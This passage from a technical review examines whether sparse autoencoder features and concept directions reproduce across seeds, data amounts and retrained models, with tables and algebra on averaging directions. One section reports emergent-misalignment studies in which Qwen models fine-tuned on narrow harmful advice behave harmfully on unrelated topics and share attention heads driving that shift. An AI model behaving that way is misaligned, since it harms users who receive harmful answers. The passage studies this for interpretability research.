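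Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data directly by training SAEs on small random fractions of the activations from Gemma-2-2B. They compared each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. The table shows the share of features that passed the strict test. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens.

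| Activations used | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million activations, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but most features still failed the test, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have settled. The BatchTopK features still had some relation to the reference. Even with 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of them, but the vectors were too far apart to pass.

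These runs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different. If the weights were the same, the table isolates the effect of data volume, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

Rare features should gain the most from extra data. Song and colleagues found that the mean cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. A feature active once per million tokens has only 500 examples in 500 million tokens. But the rarest group contained just 127 features, and more than half of the total shortfall from perfect agreement came from features active between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens, which had at least 27,000 examples each.

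Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge to the same features as both samples grow. The proof relies on two strong assumptions, that training approaches the lowest possible loss and that every dictionary reaching this loss contains the same features. The plateau at 8% suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails for TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

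## Are the features that fail to reappear just noise?

The evidence is mixed on whether the unstable features that remain after long training are only training errors that users could throw away. Removing unstable features usually changes little, but the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same part of the activation space.

### What unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much features contribute by setting their coefficients to zero and rebuilding the activations from the rest. An unstable feature is active on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still barely reduced the variance explained, while removing the stable ones reduced it substantially. The same pattern appeared when they put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2 and measured how well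 it predicted the next token.

The four-to-one ratio more than makes up for the difference in frequency, since 4 × 0.18% is 1.6 times 0.44%. It doesn't make up for differences in strength, and stable features more often have very large coefficients. Frequency is also an unreliable guide to stability. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tended to reappear in all eight other runs and the rarest tended to appear in none of them, but many features without a match were active more often than features that every run shared.

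The small effect of unstable features seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that most of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in another run. Removing large numbers of unstable features should have revealed the effect of the important ones, even though a random sample could miss a few. Delisle and Tan's much smaller training set may again explain the conflict. Gerasimov's team also normalised the activations first, which could weaken the dominant direction behind Delisle and Tan's result.

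Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B write a short explanation of each feature, and kept the explanations that predicted well where the feature would be active. The table shows how often certain words appeared in the explanations they kept.

| Word in the explanation | Reappearance rate under 5% | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
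|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |

A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled explanations but not told what the labels meant, sorted 88 of 100 new ones correctly. The difference fades quickly as features reappear more often. Those that reappear in 5–10% of runs are about as likely to have "phrase" in their explanation as "substring", although this group has only 220 features.

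### A subspace that recurs

If the unstable features were random errors, we would not expect them to point in the same directions in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues used a form of effective rank to measure how many dimensions the features spread over. Unstable features spread over about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 620 for an equal number of stable ones. They also found that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features about as well as within a single run.

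A good fit is easy to get with a large subspace. A random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains 65% of a typical vector's squared length, so the comparison is most informative when it uses few directions.

Another test avoids this problem. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions alone, then applied it to a run it had not seen. It scored about 0.7 on both the old run and the new one, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. The unstable features of separate runs therefore share something recognisable, even though hardly any of them match one another.

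The features that fail to reappear may also be of some use. When Gerasimov and colleagues started an SAE from the most reproducible features of several runs and trained it further, some of those features moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction. But they can't replace the stable ones. An SAE started from the least reproducible features did worse than one started from random weights and trained for just as long.

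### Why a plane can recur when its axes don't

Any point in a plane can be written as a combination of two axes, and many pairs of axes work. The point (3, 4) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). It is also 5 times (0.6, 0.8) plus 0 times (−0.8, 0.6). The second description is sparser because it uses only one axis, but for the point (4, 0) the first pair gives the sparser description. If the points scatter evenly in all directions, neither pair is sparser on average. More data would fix the position of the plane more precisely, but it would give no reason to prefer one pair of axes inside it.

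Statisticians have long known a version of this problem. Independent subspace analysis separates a mixed signal into mutually independent groups of sources. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* notes that the method can determine the sources only up to orthogonal transformations, such as rotations, within each group's subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to see whether this could make SAE features unstable. The model had 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in generic directions and the other 20 lying in one plane. They summed eight randomly chosen features to make each artificial activation, then trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time,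 but the subspaces these features spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

The plane breaks the spark condition, so the uniqueness theorem in the previous section doesn't apply. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* formulates the condition in terms of the smallest set of linearly dependent directions. With eight active features, that set must contain more than 16 directions, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

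Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the mismatches, because features confined to a plane would match more often. At the matching threshold, each feature covers about a quarter of the circle. If another run had three evenly spaced features in the plane, a random direction in the plane would match one of them 76% of the time. A reappearance rate of 25% therefore suggests that many of the learned features point partly out of the plane. Real unstable features can spread across many more dimensions. If 1,600 of them, roughly the number in the main GPT-2 setting, pointed in random directions within 500 dimensions, a feature's best match in another run would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

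The data in the synthetic model do contain information about the 20 features. Each feature is either absent or present at full strength, so an activation with only one of them contains exactly that feature's vector. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which one unstable SAE feature was active, subtracted the contributions of the stable features, and grouped what remained into 20 clusters. Replacing the unstable features with the cluster centres brought them much closer to the true features. This worked only because the researchers knew how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the corrected features did not improve reconstruction. Some of the instability in this model is therefore a failure of the SAE rather than a result of ambiguity in the data.

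### Curved and nested concepts

Models can also represent concepts other than the days of the week as curves or surfaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for years, temperatures and colours. An SAE can represent a shape like this with a small group of features that are all active for every point and together span the subspace containing the shape, or it can tile the shape with features that each cover one region. The SAEs in the paper fell between these two, spreading each shape over more features than it has dimensions. Most of them represented years with some features that were active for years ending in the same digit and others that carried information about the decade.

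Bhalla and colleagues argue that several sets of features can tile the same shape equally well, so runs with different starting weights may learn different sets. Their experiments compare types of SAE rather than seeds, so this is only a proposed explanation. They also found that patterns of joint activity showed which features belonged to the same shape, while decoder cosines did not. Researchers could therefore group features by joint activity in each run and check whether the groups recur across runs.

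Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show tiling in its simplest form. They trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle, and the features divided the circle into arcs. Adding features lowered the loss slightly, even though a circle has only two dimensions. Features that tile a circle would rarely count as unstable. If two runs each have eight evenly spaced features, every feature is within 22.5 degrees of one in the other run, a cosine of at least 0.92. Tiling produces unmatched features only when a shape bends through many dimensions. Michaud and colleagues also found that the SAEs stopped tiling when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, so tiling may not affect some concepts.

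Neither account explains why unstable features so often respond to the beginnings of words, but nested concepts might. For example, every word that starts with "ab" also starts with "a". Suppose "starts with a" has the direction (1, 0) and "starts with ab" adds (0, 1), so a word like "about" has the activation (1, 1). Another dictionary could keep (1, 0) but use (−2, 1) for "starts with ab", because 3 times (1, 0) plus (−2, 1) is also (1, 1). The two "ab" features are active on exactly the same words, but their cosine similarity is only 0.45, so they don't count as a match.

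This ambiguity comes from an identity in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. It would also be consistent with ReLU SAEs being more stable, since the second dictionary needs larger coefficients, which an L1 penalty discourages. But nobody has shown that it explains the unstable spelling features in GPT-2.

### The case for single features

Peng and colleagues defend the view that activations are built from a fixed set of "atomic" features. On their account, an SAE recovers the most common ones first, and a dictionary that is too small merges some of the rest into "molecules", which a larger dictionary splits up. For example, one SAE with 4,096 features had a single feature that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while an SAE with 131,072 features had separate features for these.

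They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, and common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components computed from those collections shared at most 15%, so similarity between the collections doesn't seem to explain the overlap.

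These results are good evidence that many features don't depend on the details of training, but they are less informative about the features that fail to reappear. The theory assumes a dictionary in which small groups of directions never come close to cancelling out, which rules out 20 features in one plane. If merging caused most of the instability, larger dictionaries should be more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found this in one layer of GPT-2 but not in a layer of Pythia. However, their experiments kept the number of active features fixed, and Peng and colleagues stress that this number must suit the size of the dictionary.

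### Well-explained features from a single run

A feature that appears in only one run can still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain the features of two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted which texts would activate the feature. The average score was 0.72. Features that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

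One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run had an almost unrelated direction and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But both SAEs were trained on the same activations from Pythia, so the pattern was present in the data for both runs. Its absence from the second dictionary doesn't mean that Pythia lacks it. The second SAE may have represented it with a combination of other features.

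A good explanation doesn't prove that the model learned the concept, however. In Gerasimov and colleagues' control with a randomly weighted GPT-2, automatic explanations could still score highly although hardly any features were stable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) also found high scores in randomised Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest, explanations of features from the trained and randomised versions scored about equally well. Scores fell to near chance in a control that replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

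A network with random weights still receives real text, and it gives the same word a similar activation each time the word appears. An SAE can learn a feature from this regularity, and "active on the word *tank*" can be a correct explanation of that feature. In the randomised models, features mostly responded to one token or a few, and unlike features in the trained models, they didn't become more complex in later layers. Many unstable features in the trained GPT-2 respond to similar surface patterns. Some unstable features may therefore describe the text going into the model rather than anything the model computes from it.

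Stability and explanation scores each detect errors that the other misses. A good explanation shows that a feature tracks some pattern in the text. A high reappearance rate shows that the SAE's starting weights did not create the feature. In GPT-2, a high rate also depended on the model having been trained.

### Matched features with different effects

Even a feature that reappears may not do the same thing in both runs, because its direction determines only what it adds to an activation, while the encoder determines when it is active and how strongly. For example, two features could both add a "dog" direction to an image model's activations, one on patches showing ears and the other on patches showing tails.

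Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee that the same features will be active on the same input. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally accurately while using different features. In their TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M, which had 40 active features per token, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active features was only 0.40. Roughly 23 of the 40 features active on a token in one run had their match active in the other.

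Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on vision encoders, which turn an image into one vector per patch. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer, ran the later layers, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. Removing the feature's match from an SAE with another seed gave a second change, δ′. The error is

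ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If the second change points the same way as the first but is half as large, the error is exactly 0.25.

In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs and tested 2,560 matched pairs. A match is strong if the cosine between the two decoder directions and the cosine between the two sets of encoder weights are both above 0.7.

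| Setting | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. In a third control, which used SAEs trained on random noise with the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. Chance therefore does not explain the passes in the table. No weak match passed in any of the three settings, but many strong matches failed, so the usual test for a shared feature is too lenient for this purpose.

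A second formula shows why. At the layer where the feature is removed, before any later layers run, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across all image patches, and r is the overall size of the second feature's coefficients relative to the first's. If two features have identical directions and coefficients of equal overall size but ρ is 0.8, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.6, or 0.4, and the pair fails. The error is at least 1 − (cρ)² for any r, so a pair can pass at this layer only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 between its directions would fail even if both features were active on the same patches.

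Li also confirmed that matching directions are not enough. Li made a copy of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but reassigned the encoder weights among the features. Every feature then had a match in the copy with a cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

The error at the edited layer is a good substitute for the full test. It predicted the wrong outcome for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with up to 86 for a rule based only on the cosines. At DINOv2's layer 6, it needed about a hundredth of the full test's extra computing time. It can fail because later layers can magnify a small difference. For one pair, the error was 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output, and this disagreement persisted on new images.

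Li also checked whether several features in the second SAE could together reproduce the contribution of one in the first. A weighted sum of all the second SAE's contributions, fitted to that of the first SAE's feature, passed for at most 11 of the weak matches in each setting. This makes it unlikely that the second SAE had split most of the missing features into parts.

It doesn't rule out a shared subspace with different axes. Suppose one run has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the other has features along the diagonals. The (1, 1) diagonal is active for inputs at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). To reproduce the effect of removing the (1, 0) feature, the weighted sum would have to include this diagonal for the first input and leave it out for the second, but its weight is the same for both. A better test would estimate the whole subspace spanned by the unstable features separately from each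 run, remove each estimate in turn, and compare the effects. If the runs differ only in their choice of axes, the effects should be nearly the same.

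## Do the same directions appear when the model itself is trained again?

Each comparison in the last two sections was between SAEs trained on the same fixed model, so the cosine between two of their directions had a clear meaning. If the model itself is retrained, the cosine between a direction from the first model and one from the second has no clear meaning, because independently trained networks don't share a coordinate system.

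Suppose network A stores a text's formality, p, and its length, q, as the activation (p, q). Network B stores the same two quantities rotated by 90 degrees, as (−q, p). If B's later weights are rotated in the same way, the two networks produce identical outputs. The formality direction is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, so the cosine between them is 0. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), mixes formality with length in both networks. Projecting an activation onto it gives (p + q)/2 in A and (p − q)/2 in B, so length even enters with opposite signs.

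### Aligning two networks

The usual remedy is to run both networks on the same inputs and find the rotation that brings their activations closest together. Let the rows of X_A and X_B be the two networks' activations on those inputs, with the mean subtracted. Among matrices that preserve lengths and angles, the orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix R that minimises ‖X_B R − X_A‖². The solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of X_BᵀX_A.

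In the example, a text with p = 1 and q = 0 has the activation (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. A text with p = 0 and q = 1 has (0, 1) in A and (−1, 0) in B. Rotating B's space clockwise by 90 degrees makes its activations match A's for both texts. The rotation also turns B's formality direction into (1, 0), so its cosine with A's direction is 1 and averaging the two makes sense.

The map can also create agreement that isn't there. In 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million free parameters and can turn any direction exactly onto any other. If we fitted it on the two honesty directions we wanted to compare, they would agree perfectly whatever the networks had learned. Fitting it on many inputs doesn't necessarily prevent this. If two networks gave 100 inputs completely random activations, those 100 vectors would be nearly perpendicular to one another in both networks, so a rotation could match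 the pairs with an average cosine of about 0.99. On new inputs, the cosine would be close to zero. We therefore have to test the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* includes such a test for language models from different families. It fits a rotation on the Jacobian-lens directions of 6,000 words and tests it on 300 others with different stems. A control fits the rotation on shuffled word pairs. On the new words, the rotation gives 92% of the steering effect of the best unconstrained linear map, so letting the map also stretch the space adds little. The 92% is not a comparison with the receiving model's own vectors.

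Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions transferred from one model to another with the receiving model's own. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and fitted linear maps between each pair on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. To transfer a difference of means, which is a displacement in activation space, from model A to model B, they applied the A-to-B map. For a probe, which reads a concept from activations, they used the transpose of the B-to-A map.

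For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. The probes' percentages are somewhat inflated because the original probes scored close to perfect. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65–79% and did better than the differences of means in nine of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones, which may account for some of the lost steering effect.

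### Language models that differ only in their seed

The best direct test of different seeds uses nine training runs of Pythia-70M. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on one run and applied it to the others. In the middle and later layers, it reconstructed their activations worse than a constant guess. With an orthogonal map between runs, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The map's distance from the identity was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. A random rotation would leave raw cosines between the seeds' directions at chance level.

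The recovered reconstruction is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In a smaller network, McCann found that an SAE explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, almost as much as it explained for another seed's rotated activations. A more demanding test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, so the rotation helped a lot, but much of the disagreement remained.

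One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different seeds matched with an average cosine of 0.91–0.93 at intermediate layers. If the spaces differed by a random rotation, the best of 4,096 candidates should reach only about 0.16. McCann argues that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated space, but rotating the activations should rotate both. The match could also arise if the SAEs started from the same weights and their decoders changed little in training.

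McCann also added difference-of-means vectors from one seed's model to the other models without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. This measures the size of the change, not whether it went towards the intended concept. McCann didn't steer Pythia with the rotated vectors, which would have been the natural next test. The evidence for a shared direction across seeds therefore comes mostly from reconstruction in very small models, by a single independent researcher.

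### Comparisons that need no alignment

Some quantities don't depend on the coordinates. Suppose that in network A, the gradient of an output is (2, 1) and the formality direction is (1, 0). The output's sensitivity to formality is their dot product, which is 2. In network B, the gradient is (−1, 2) and the formality direction is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is again 2. We can therefore compare the sign of a concept's effect across networks. We can also compare its size if both directions have a common scale, such as the distance between the two groups of examples. A probe's accuracy and the layer where a concept becomes readable are also directly comparable.

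Models trained with different seeds can reach similar accuracy while giving many different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with the seed changing both the starting weights and the data order. Probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, reached similar scores across seeds and improved at the same stages of training. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. But two models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately in their answers to the same multiple-choice questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

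The sign of a concept's effect can be much less stable. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network five times to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms. Each run used the same data and the same split between training and test patients, but a different seed, which changed the starting weights and the order of the batches. They computed TCAV scores for three concepts at three depths, using 200 CAVs from resampled examples for each score. They built the CAVs only from 10-second windows not labelled as fibrillation, so that the CAVs would not simply learn the diagnosis.

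For each concept, the table shows the number of networks, out of five, in which it had a significant positive or negative effect on the prediction of fibrillation. A "reversal" means the effect was significant in the original network and significant with the opposite sign in at least one other.

| Concept | Depth | Positive | Negative | Not significant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
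| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reversal |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicates |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |

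Jennah and colleagues count three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results. Their own rule for a replication requires a significant effect in all five networks, so the third replication should count as inconclusive. Using 200 CAVs per score did not prevent the reversals, because resampling examples within one network doesn't show what another network would have learned.

The reversals don't prove that the networks use the concepts in opposite ways. The CAVs were logistic classifiers, and Pahde and colleagues showed that correlated noise can give such a classifier a positive or negative sensitivity to a concept the model ignores. That noise could easily differ between retrained networks. With 200 CAVs, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so some reversals may be between two weak effects. Repeating the analysis with CAVs computed as differences of means would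 help separate these explanations.

The study covers only one architecture and 84 day-long recordings, and it appeared in the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications*, which has a modest reputation. The study is good evidence that a sign can reverse after retraining, but not of how often this happens.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) report in *PhysSAE* that effects can be stable even when features are not. They trained small networks to solve six differential equations, using three seeds per equation, then trained three SAEs on each network. Matched features from SAEs on the same network had a mean cosine of only 0.35, not far above the cosine of about 0.26 expected by chance for the best of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions.

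Patil and colleagues located a feature's effect by removing the feature and measuring the smallest share of the equation's domain, in space and time, that contained 80% of the change in the output. They report that this share was stable across network seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations. The table they cite gives standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33, but these also include differences between concepts, so they can't confirm or refute the reported stability across seeds.

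The share measures how concentrated a feature's effect is but not where it occurs, so two features with effects in opposite corners of the domain could have the same share. It is also a weak test of whether the directions agree. The features come from the last hidden layer, which a single linear step turns into the output, so removing a feature changes the output at each point by the feature's coefficient there times a constant. The feature's direction determines this constant, which cancels out of the share. The shares can therefore be stable even if the directions are completely different.

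### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Fine-tuning usually changes a trained model only slightly, so fine-tuned copies largely keep the original's coordinates. In *Personality Vector* (2025), the activations of a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for a personality trait had a cosine similarity above 0.90 with those of the original model prompted to show the same trait. On unrelated maths problems, fine-tuning hardly changed the activations. The maths result is more convincing, since activations often have high cosine similarity simply because they share an offset.

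Longer training moves the coordinates further. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed directions for character traits through a single pretraining run. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, and the similarity then rose steadily. Even so, the early directions steered the later model effectively. For one Pythia run, McCann found that the rotation between an early checkpoint and the final one was about half as large as the rotation between two seeds.

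Several teams have compared copies of a model that developed emergent misalignment from different data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six such datasets. For each copy, they took the difference of means between its harmful and harmless answers. The directions from the copies trained on financial, medical and sports advice had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another. The cosine between the copies trained on legal and security advice was also 0.81.

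Some of this agreement may come from the original Qwen. It probably already represented the difference between harmful and harmless text, so the fine-tuned copies could have similar directions even if fine-tuning had added nothing in common. Computing the same direction in the original model would show how much was there before fine-tuning. All six runs also used the same seed, so they test the effect of different data rather than different seeds.

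Directions from different copies can still disagree when the copies share coordinates. Weckauff and colleagues also computed a direction for whether each copy described itself as misaligned, and the cosines between copies ranged from 0.13 to 0.89. But probes for self-description transferred between copies better than probes for harmful behaviour did, so a low cosine between two differences of means doesn't mean that a probe from one copy will fail in the other.

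Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of a model that produce its misalignment direction in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In all three, the activations had shifted strongly towards that copy's misalignment direction by layer 23. The researchers then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much each contributed to this shift. The same three heads were in the top five for every copy, whereas random rankings would almost never share even one.

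These heads also affected behaviour. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced harmful answers from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, 51% to 13% for the financial copy and 42% to 11% for the sports copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. Haseeb and Tahir then moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, the transplanted outputs restored 59–119% of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. The tests used only nine prompts, but the transplants worked without rotation, which is strong evidence that the copies still shared the original model's coordinates.

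## What does averaging several directions do?

When several runs on the same model return different directions, an obvious remedy is to average them. Averaging keeps the component they share and shrinks the differences between them. This helps only if the shared component is the concept, and how much it helps depends on the number of runs and how similar their directions are.

### The algebra of a mean direction

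Suppose n runs return vectors u₁ to uₙ, each scaled to length 1, and each is a mixture of a shared unit vector s and a leftover part of its own:

uᵢ = √c · s + √(1 − c) · eᵢ.

The leftovers eᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to s and to one another. Independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this describes independent noise well. The cosine between any two runs is √c · √c = c, and the cosine between one run and s is √c.

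Averaging leaves the shared part at its full size. The average of n perpendicular unit vectors has a squared length of 1/n, so the leftovers shrink. The mean m therefore satisfies

‖m‖² = c + (1 − c)/n = (1 + (n − 1)c)/n,

and its cosine with the shared vector is √c divided by its length:

cos(m, s) = √(nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

The table gives the results for ten runs, and the number of runs needed for a cosine of 0.99 with s.

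| Cosine between runs (c) | One run's cosine with s | Length of the mean of ten | Cosine of that mean with s | Runs needed for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 444 |

When the cosine between runs is only c = 0.1, averaging ten runs more than doubles their cosine with the shared vector s, but the mean is still 44 degrees away from s. If two teams each average their own n runs, the cosine between their means is nc/(1 + (n − 1)c), which is the square of each mean's cosine with s. With c = 0.1 and ten runs each, that is only 0.53. The expression is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

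With difference of means, averaging over fresh draws is a way to use more data. If ten runs each use 50 new examples per group, the average of their unscaled vectors is exactly the difference of means for all 500 examples per group. Averaging logistic probes with an L2 penalty is not equivalent to training one probe on all the data, because the penalty biases each small run in a similar way and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

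### What the shared part may contain

The shared part s includes anything that all the runs have in common, including a shared mistake, so it may not be the concept. If every run reuses the same 50 concept pictures and redraws only the random ones, the sampling error from the 50 pictures is the same in every run, and averaging doesn't remove it. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of a starting vector that all the runs share, or of a question format that appears only in the positive examples.

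Suppose s is 0.6 times the concept direction plus 0.8 times a perpendicular direction for the question format, and c is 0.5. A single run then has a cosine of 0.42 with the concept direction. The mean of ten runs has a cosine of 0.57, and averaging more runs can't raise this above 0.6. Two teams that each averaged ten runs would get means with a cosine of 0.91 with each other, which they could mistake for strong evidence that they had found the concept direction.

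Now suppose each run uses a different format, and the format directions are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between runs falls from 0.5 to 0.18, because only the concept is still shared. But the mean of ten runs now has a cosine of 0.83 with the concept. Runs that are less similar can therefore have a better average, provided they differ in features unrelated to the concept. It makes sense to vary the templates, contrast examples and starting vectors before averaging, instead of changing only the seed.

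### Patterns that a mean can hide

The formula for the length of the mean holds for any unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of c. The formula for the cosine with s assumes a single shared direction, which an average cosine can't establish.

For example, suppose half the runs return a vector a and the other half return a perpendicular vector b. The cosine is 1 within each half and 0 between them, so the average cosine between runs approaches 0.5 as the number of runs grows. Runs that return noisy versions of a single direction, with c = 0.5, have the same average cosine. But in the first case, the mean vector is 45 degrees from each of two reproducible directions, and no run returned it.

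The second-moment matrix, M = (1/n) Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ, distinguishes these cases. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular axes. For unit vectors, each eigenvalue is the share of the runs' total squared length along its axis, so the eigenvalues add up to 1. One noisy direction gives one large eigenvalue, (1 + (n − 1)c)/n, and n − 1 small ones of (1 − c)/n each. Two equal perpendicular clusters give two eigenvalues of 0.5. The table compares five patterns for ten runs.

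| Pattern | Average cosine | Length of mean | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy direction, c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Two perpendicular clusters of five | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Evenly spaced round a plane | −0.11 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five copies of a vector, five of its opposite | −0.11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All perpendicular | 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

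The length of the mean and the eigenvalues each miss differences that the other detects. The clusters and the evenly spaced vectors have the same eigenvalues, but only the clusters have a nonzero mean. The opposite vectors also average to zero, although they all lie on one line. This can happen with principal components, because their signs are arbitrary. Fixing the signs before averaging, or using the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue instead of the mean, solves the problem. Even both measures together can miss a difference. Vectors spread evenly over an arc of 160 degrees have a mean of length 0.71 and eigenvalues of 0.56 and 0.44, much like the two clusters. A list of the pairwise cosines would distinguish them, because the cosines for the clusters are all one or zero.

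If the directions form two clusters, replacing them with their mean loses information. For example, if the clusters are centered on orthogonal directions a and b, removing the mean direction from an activation that lies along a removes only half of its squared length, while removing the plane that contains a and b removes all of it.

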